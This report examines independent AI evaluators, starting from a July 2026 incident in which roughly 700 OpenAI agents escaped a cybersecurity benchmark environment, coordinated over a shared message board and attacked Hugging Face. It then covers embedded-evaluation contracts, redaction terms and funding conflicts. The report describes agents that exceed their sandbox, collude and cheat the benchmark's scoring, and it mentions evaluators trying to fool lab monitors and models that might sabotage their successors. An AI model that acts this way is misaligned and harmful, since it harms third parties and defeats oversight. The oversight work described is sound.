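In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own, and it said so publicly the next day.

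OpenAI came under pressure to explain the incident. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions and said the company was still investigating. Ticong's *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had asked OpenAI to release the agents' records. On 28 July METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents, and it reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day.

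OpenAI requested the investigation, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who worked on contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August.

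OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but the team used its drafts to point out gaps in the data, and each time OpenAI invited it back. On the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board. Some of these were also in the first set. The team estimated that it ended up with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on that board during the week of the attack.

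About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The press had been describing a much smaller incident. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted the new figure with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. The investigators also corrected the usual account of the motive. The agents already had a way to produce answers and seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate.

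There was too much evidence for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the message board held 1.2 million entries. The investigators gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the team checked what it could. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often accepted the attacking agents' view of events too readily. They saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but could not rule it out. The main counts are probably roughly right, because the team also traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, but its account of what the attacking agents were thinking deserves more caution.

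OpenAI set the dates, and the agreement limited the team to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could also remove non-public information. In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader praised OpenAI for allowing the work but called the team far too small and its remit far too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI controlled the redactions and any future invitation. Others replied that the report was still much better than having only OpenAI's account, and the corrections to the public record support that view.

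The investigators soon had audiences in Washington. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* listed Cotra among three speakers due to brief senators on 16 September, and METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate two weeks later. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI's role. The incident might well have led him to do so without METR's report, since House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) had asked OpenAI for a briefing on 31 July, when the investigators were still on their first visit.

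Relations with OpenAI also grew closer. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings) as outside assessors. Mother Jones criticised the limits on their access, and OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

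### Did they earn it?

METR and Apollo have produced work that people had good reason to take seriously. METR showed its independence most clearly by publishing a result that seemed to conflict with its famous chart. In a randomised trial published in 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Sceptics were quick to cite the trial. After a follow-up, METR estimated in early 2026 that the tools now probably gave a speedup of about 20%. Labs have also used outside advice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that reviewers' recommendations changed its experiments on how far a criminal could modify its gpt-oss models, and METR was one of the reviewers.

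Merit can't explain how ARC Evals first gained recognition, because it already had partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic when it published its first public report on its evaluations. Personal ties are a likelier explanation. Barnes had worked on safety research at OpenAI and had held shares in the company. She has written that in 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity. This doesn't prove that OpenAI chose ARC because of her, but a lab sharing an unreleased model would naturally prefer people it knew. Ties were not enough by themselves, though, since Barnes had the same history in 2024, when AI Lab Watch found that METR had gone about a year without special access.

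Labs also wanted outside endorsement, and OpenAI has been fairly open about this. It says it invites outside testers partly to "foster trust" in its evaluations and safeguards, as well as to catch what its own staff have missed. The desire for endorsement helps explain why evaluators appear in system cards so often. It explains less well why OpenAI kept inviting Apollo after several uncomfortable findings, when it could have found a more obliging tester. It also doesn't explain why the time horizon became popular with investors and forecasters, who had no interest in making a lab look safe.

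Incidents affected when small evaluators gained recognition more than which ones gained it. METR's agreement with OpenAI came eight days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. Without the attack, OpenAI probably would not have opened more than a thousand raw transcripts to outsiders that summer. But METR had published its Frontier Risk Report two months earlier, with OpenAI taking part, and had a proposal for an investigation ready. Six of the seven questions OpenAI agreed to closely resembled questions in that proposal.

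Good work therefore mattered most once a group already had access, or when it studied something that needed none. For all other work, labs still decided which groups could do it. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." The Hugging Face investigators disclosed that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had affected their judgment during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI might never have given access to an equally able group that was less considerate of its interests.

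## On what terms do labs let evaluators inside?

In an embedded evaluation, outsiders work inside a lab for weeks or months and see some of what its employees see. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He promised that Anthropic would bring in evaluators and give them the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would match the promise. He used the phrase "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

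Both companies also made promises about publication. Amodei said evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported, and within days OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

These promises went well beyond what labs had been offering. In November 2025 OpenAI had published extracts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers needed its written approval to publish anything based on the work, and one extract made the contract's terms confidential. METR and Redwood had better access when they tested OpenAI's monitoring in July and August 2026, but not much more freedom. Their two researchers could use internal code and talk to some technical staff, under escort and on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises", according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.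 OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The researchers had no right to disclose what OpenAI had removed.

Evaluators wanted to work inside labs because they can learn little from a finished model about how the lab handled it beforehand. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model might, for example, sabotage its successor while only the lab's own staff are using it. Apollo stood to gain from this argument, since it was already preparing to do embedded work. But METR's experience supports it. During three weeks inside Anthropic earlier that year, METR tried to fool the company's internal monitors, which no customer could have done.

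### Negotiating over publication

After the pledges, the contracts still had to be written. In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that both companies wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to one person.

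The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have employees watch the embedded teams at work. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If that rule had covered whole organisations, METR would have had to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

Another source told Reuters that what labs regard as intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Suppose a new training method makes a model much better at breaking into computers. Rivals would like to know about it, and an evaluator can't fully explain the danger without describing the method.

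Anthropic replied that seeking significant control did not accurately describe all of its discussions, so it may have described some of them. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. For firms new to it, Anthropic kept the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate.

OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer monitoring exercise was at least one exception to that practice.

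Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI had already asked assessors in September to test four areas and follow seven principles, including giving it time to fix problems before publication. Software companies ask for the same thing, with good reason when a report describes a security flaw that attackers could use. The case for delay is weaker when the finding is that a lab supervised its models carelessly. Also in September, evaluators published their own conditions in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers.

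### Anthropic's three tiers and its agreement with METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given a team from METR employee-level access. CNA reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. In September, Anthropic had named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but had not yet settled what Faculty could see or publish.

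UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, describes Anthropic's three-tier system for evaluators. Evaluators in the bottom tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

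METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may ask for redactions only of certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR may then tell readers what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. This is a stronger right than only reporting that a redaction took place, because a lab that removes too much risks public criticism from the evaluator it chose.

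Under the tiers, Amodei's phrase "without editorial control" does not apply to every evaluator. Those in the bottom tier are in much the same position as OpenAI's testers were in 2025. Anthropic has a fair point that a newcomer may misread a test result, but a right to comment would deal with that, so Anthropic does not need a right to refuse publication. The approval requirement also gives new evaluators a reason to be agreeable until Anthropic trusts them to publish freely.

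Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that the comparison counts against the company. Large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice, he said, while six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that the six would face as much paperwork as employees do and spend most of their time keeping up with it. Bank examiners also work for a public authority, whereas Anthropic chose METR itself and no regulator can make it keep the arrangement.

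Three weeks later, on 5 November, METR published a report on Anthropic that it had produced under different terms. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work was separate from the embedded programme and began well before it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. It estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

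Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This was sometimes hard, because describing a redaction accurately could reveal the information it was meant to protect. The AI blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, the factors that might stop research from speeding up further. Readers therefore have little means of checking METR's statement that it saw no clear bottleneck.

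McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that details of what is driving the speedup are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. Anthropic did let METR publish the awkward conclusion that the company was accelerating while its chief executive called for a slowdown. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research is getting faster.

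The October terms might have produced a fuller report. Evidence about what speeds up research does not obviously count as customer data, legal advice or model architecture, so Anthropic would have had weaker grounds for removing it. But CNA introduces these categories with "such as", so the full list may be longer. METR's first report under the October agreement will be better evidence of how Anthropic interprets the agreement.

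### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. It had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and linked these agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out shared protocols on matters such as disputes, conflicts of interest and publication timing, but the four organisations address different questions and have different access.

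Apollo has the most detailed public agreement. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. The team will ask whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. These questions closely follow the four claims that every developer must be able to make, according to Apollo Research's earlier *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (1 October 2026).

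OpenAI will let Apollo query versions of a model saved at different points in training, and see relevant code, data and records of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. This access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses a security risk or threatens its intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

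Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and it can suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Apollo will publish two reports, and it may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to the terms thezvi quotes.

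Suppose an authorised engineer tells an Apollo evaluator over lunch that her team switched off a monitor for a week in September because it was slowing a training run. Apollo can't publish this based only on what she said. If the monitoring records show a week-long gap, Apollo has verified the gap itself and can publish it, subject to redaction. But that week may fall outside the agreed period, in which case Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it sought an attestation, did not get one, and can't say whether monitoring was continuous, but readers would not learn about the conversation or that the monitor was switched off.

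The rule has a sensible purpose, because an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story. OpenAI may also have legal reasons for caution, because California had just sued it over incidents including the Hugging Face attack, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a request for attestation reveals to OpenAI what Apollo has heard. If only three people knew about the monitor, the company could probably guess who mentioned it, and staff who see that risk may say less.

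METR's agreement with OpenAI has two parts. In the first, which is settled, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can query saved versions of the model and examine transcripts from training and testing, as well as the records of OpenAI's misalignment monitoring. METR chooses its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more, which gives it more freedom than the Hugging Face investigators, who had seven fixed questions. The second part would be a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but METR and OpenAI have not yet agreed on its scope.

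Transluce will examine OpenAI's evaluations instead of testing for misalignment directly. It wants to know whether the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training are good enough to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. This could have a wide effect, because OpenAI uses such tests on one model after another and would repeat any blind spot in them.

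Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that starts in early December and runs through Christmas and New Year. Transluce will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety documents. It can ask for more during the pilot, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI approves the embedded staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

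Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redaction to that committee, which is separate from the staff it is assessing but still part of OpenAI's governance.

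Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI looks least like an audit. Goodfire's researchers will use its software to study models' internal workings, monitor training runs and track down unwanted behaviour. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi says this seems "a lot like" contract work. He adds that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, so it has at least shown it can refuse OpenAI. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but the public won't learn much from it about whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

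The table compares the five agreements. "Not stated" means that neither the parties' announcements nor the press accounts discussed here specify the term.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people; length not stated | Six people, four months | Not stated | Six weeks; number of people not stated | Not stated |
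| Systems and messages visible | Tools like those of Anthropic's risk teams; messages not stated | Selected models, code, data and training records; no Slack | Models, transcripts and monitoring records from one run; no Slack | Selected models, tests, transcripts and documents; no Slack | "Deep access" to models and systems; no Slack |
| Who may be interviewed | Staff encouraged to share as with colleagues | Staff authorised by OpenAI | Not stated | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Not stated |
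| Who sets the questions | METR | Agreed, close to Apollo's proposal | METR, within one run | Agreed: quality of alignment tests | Not stated |
| Redaction | Limited categories; METR can describe and dispute it | Confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect | Confidential information | Non-public information; Transluce can report the effect | Confidential information |
| What may be published | Assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Two reports | Findings after redaction | Results on released models only | Some findings as work progresses |

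### Did the companies keep their promises?

Anthropic has come close to meeting its pledge, at least on paper, but only for one evaluator, METR. METR has tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams, Anthropic's staff can talk to METR much as they talk to colleagues, and the company has given up its veto over publication. The pledge also depends on conduct that a contract can't fully guarantee, such as whether busy engineers answer METR's questions and how broadly Anthropic's lawyers read "model architecture".

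OpenAI has not given its assessors employee-like access. Transluce, which has reason to stay on good terms with the company, writes that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo calls its arrangement a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could see Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She suggested that someone who could speak only to approved colleagues and had no Slack would hardly count as an employee.

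Interviews and messages matter because documents show only what a company decided to write down. Von Arx said that employees help researchers find their blind spots. An assessor reading a safety report may not think to ask about a test the team dropped from it. An employee might mention the test, or an old Slack thread might show people arguing about it.

Critics inside the field took the announcement as a retreat. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that the company now wanted to "quietly walk back" Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. Both men had a grievance against OpenAI, but Korbak had also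 been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators and knew how such arrangements work in practice.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects to the different terms for each assessor and to OpenAI's say over much of what they investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support most of the article's description. Different terms may be justified, since a group that examines training runs needs different records from one that reviews test design. It is less clear why the question under study should determine which employees an assessor may speak to.

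The complaint about short pilots is only partly fair. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will put in about 520 working days. That is nearly thirty times the 18 days that the three Hugging Face investigators had in total, at six days each, although Apollo's subject is also much wider. The complaint is fairer for Transluce's six-week pilot, and neither pilot is the continuing presence that Altman's pledge seemed to describe.

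METR had set out a more demanding standard in October, in a proposal for what it calls alignment assessments. These would broadly survey misalignment across a company to find out how badly its AI agents could plausibly behave. Mother Jones quotes METR's view that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. That would include the code for training models and the company's simulation tools. METR also asked to analyse internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

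OpenAI's agreement with METR is narrower. METR will survey only one training run, so its findings may not hold for models that OpenAI trained differently. OpenAI says METR will have access to saved models, transcripts and monitoring records, but does not mention the training code or a review of past incidents. Nathan Calvin of Encode called the scope "extremely narrow", but he thought the four collaborations were reasonable if OpenAI treated them as a first step.

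None of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and thezvi regards checking this as an evaluator's main job. An assessor could find that OpenAI's alignment tests are excellent without learning whether managers ignored the results before a release. Transluce's planned second assessment would come closer, because OpenAI says it will include information on how test results inform release decisions. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers safety practices and incidents from the start.

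The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models also conflicts with the reasons for embedding evaluators. Apollo's case for embedding them rests on dangers that arise before release. Transluce can study at least one unreleased model, but if it finds a serious problem, the board committee will hear about it and the public may not. OpenAI can reasonably want to keep an unannounced product secret, but it could do that by withholding the model's name and technical details while letting Transluce describe the behaviour.

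OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila said the company expects to "deepen these relationships over time" and to share what it learns. OpenAI also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims.

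Nobody has agreed on a standard, and OpenAI has reason to be careful with four organisations working inside at once. But Altman himself set a standard when he said "employee-like", and by November Anthropic had shown that a lab could offer METR something much closer to it. OpenAI's reply explains why a first attempt might be cautious, but not why Altman promised more two months earlier. According to thezvi, the November announcement did not mention his pledge.

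The November terms clearly improve on OpenAI's earlier practice. A year before, a tester could have signed a contract that kept its own terms secret. Now Apollo can explain the limits on its work, and Transluce will list the requests that OpenAI turned down. Both can also tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions, whereas METR and Redwood could not themselves disclose redactions in the summer.

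Those disclosures should show whether access deepens. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and more of the alignment tests, but have not finalised the details.

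## Who pays independent evaluators, and does it bias them?

METR takes no fee for its work inside Anthropic, but Anthropic pays Accenture for similar work. An evaluator that depends on a lab's money has a reason to judge that lab leniently. Funding from other sources creates other pressures, which are often weaker but harder to see.

| Source of support | Example | Pressure on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
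| Philanthropy | METR | Keep a few large donors, some of whom may have invested in labs |
| Payment by the lab | Accenture at Anthropic | Keep the client |
| Free models and computing credits | METR, Transluce | Stay on good terms with the lab |
| Government grants and contracts | METR's work for the European AI Office | Follow the agency's priorities and survive budget cuts |
| Venture capital | Vals AI, Goodfire | Grow fast, perhaps by selling to labs |
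| Pooled funds | The AI Safety Fund | Satisfy whoever runs the fund |

### METR's donors

METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) compares this with the $13.6 million METR received in 2024. The comparison may exaggerate the growth, because commitments can cover several years, while the 2024 figure covers only one. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* stretches the number further by doubling it to $142 million a year, which assumes METR would raise the same amount every six months.

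METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, which pools money from several donors and is housed at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million, out of $38 million for a joint project with the research institute RAND. METR's share was about twice what it spent in 2024. A charity would find it hard to ignore a donor of that size, though METR now has many other donors.

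METR's ban on money from AI companies extends to their staff. According to METR's *Why donate?*, the organisation can't take donations made "by or at the direction of" frontier-lab employees, so an employee can't get around the ban by asking a foundation to send the money. In an earlier appeal for donations, METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule probably puts METR at some disadvantage, because many lab employees hold valuable shares and METR competes with labs for researchers.

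METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, some critics doubt that METR is independent, because it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. One of these critics is David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but this doesn't address the concern about investors.

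The most widely shared version of the objection concerns Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. In September 2026 the Substack author Kevin Bass claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that these support METR. Protos reported the claim without verifying it. The part about the shares has some support, since Forbes had reported that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. Forbes later put the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion.

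Moskovitz answered that the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. This deals with the charge of greed, but a foundation that holds Anthropic shares still has more to give away when Anthropic does well. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. Good Ventures' latest tax filing does not show where the shares are held, because it groups private investments into general categories without naming Anthropic.

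The link from these organisations to METR is weaker. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on METR's published list of supporters, but the list is incomplete and some of the funds on it pool money from unnamed donors, so it doesn't rule out a connection. The firmest link dates from 2022, when Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center while METR was still a team there. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

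METR's list gives Sacks better evidence than the viral post did. In May 2021, Anthropic announced its first large funding round, led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, participating. METR thanks Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has been mainly funded by Tallinn. It also thanks individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, which has invested in Anthropic. The list doesn't give amounts or show whether Tallinn or Schmidt still holds Anthropic shares.

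METR has disclosed its staff's ties to lab employees, which lets readers take those ties into account but doesn't weaken them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises METR's candour but argues that it would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the standard for accountants. Accountants who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally count as conflicted.

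These links are weaker than a fee, since a donor with Anthropic shares is only one of METR's many supporters. No evidence has emerged that any supporter has asked METR to change a finding, and METR's November report on Anthropic reached a conclusion that was awkward for the company. Bias is more likely to come from a shared outlook than from donors' instructions. METR's staff and some of its donors come from the same circles as Anthropic's founders, so they may find Anthropic's explanations more convincing than another company's. Readers can't easily test this, because METR avoided comparing the four companies it examined in its Frontier Risk Report.

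### Free access is also a form of support

METR refuses labs' money but not their models or computing. It has disclosed that several labs let it use their models for free in its research, even when it isn't evaluating anything for them. A lab that took offence at a report could therefore disrupt METR's other work by withdrawing that access, as well as refuse the next evaluation.

OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators free access worth about 5% of what METR spent in 2024. METR could now pay for that much access out of donations, and would then rely on labs for one less favour. But labs don't sell the public access to unreleased models or internal records, so even an evaluator with unlimited donations would need a lab's goodwill to see them.

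OpenAI's offer to cover Transluce's computing costs is reasonable where those costs come from testing OpenAI's own models, since donors' money would otherwise go to the company being tested. A fixed credit agreed in advance also puts less pressure on the evaluator than one the lab can stop halfway through.

### When a lab pays

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath shows how secrecy can do damage even if the work is sound. Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of original and very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding the same day, in a revised version of its paper. In January 2025 a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many people who worked on the problems had not known about the funding.

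OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems to check whether it had.

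Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The earlier score may still have been accurate, because OpenAI had tested a different version, probably with more computing power, and on an earlier set of problems. But Epoch published its result even though it was inconvenient for its funder. The harm was to the mathematicians, who could not make an informed decision about whether to help OpenAI, and to readers who thought no lab was behind the benchmark.

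Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists every donation of $70,000 or more, so readers can see that Epoch depends heavily on one funder. Coefficient Giving has given it over $34 million since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Bass tried to trace Moskovitz's money to METR, and this disclosure makes the same link easier to document for Epoch.

When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September 2026, it disclosed that it would fund the work directly because the work was urgent, and said that in the long term money should come from "pooled or government sources". The Straits Times reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, as an investment rather than a fee.

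NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict, even though Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture nine months earlier. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude, Anthropic's model. The deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest enterprise customers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*. Accenture now earns money by helping other companies use Claude. If Faculty, Accenture's AI business, found that Claude was unsafe for ordinary companies, Accenture's consultants would have to explain this to the clients they had sold it to.

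Accenture is at least not tied to one lab. It announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic saying that Accenture will do the same evaluation work for other developers. Losing a client would also hurt a firm of Accenture's size less than it would hurt a nonprofit with 30 staff.

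Arthur Andersen was a large accountancy firm, but its size did not keep it honest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that it earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company it was auditing, and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, but no similar law covers AI evaluators.

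Evaluators proposed a similar rule in an open letter on the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal. More than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed the letter, which called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, the letter said, an evaluator should not be owned or governed by frontier labs, "should not have other significant commercial business with them", and should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

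Accenture meets the first condition but clearly fails the second. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also points out this conflict. Whether Accenture meets the third depends on a contract that isn't public. METR appears to meet all three. The letter is less strict than METR's own policy because it allows a lab to pay an evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

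That exception is sensible, since few organisations can raise money as METR does, but it leaves a large gap. A lab can pay a fixed fee for each report and not hire an evaluator again after an unfavourable one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the worry to CNBC from an auditor's point of view: "Is my business going to dry up?" That fear can affect a report even if the contract doesn't mention findings.

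### Investors and governments

Venture capital can let an evaluator operate for a while without depending on AI labs for money. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do tasks in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. But its investors will want a return, and AI labs are obvious customers for a company that tests models. It would be better for the public if the customers were businesses choosing between models, because they lose money if a test makes a bad product look good.

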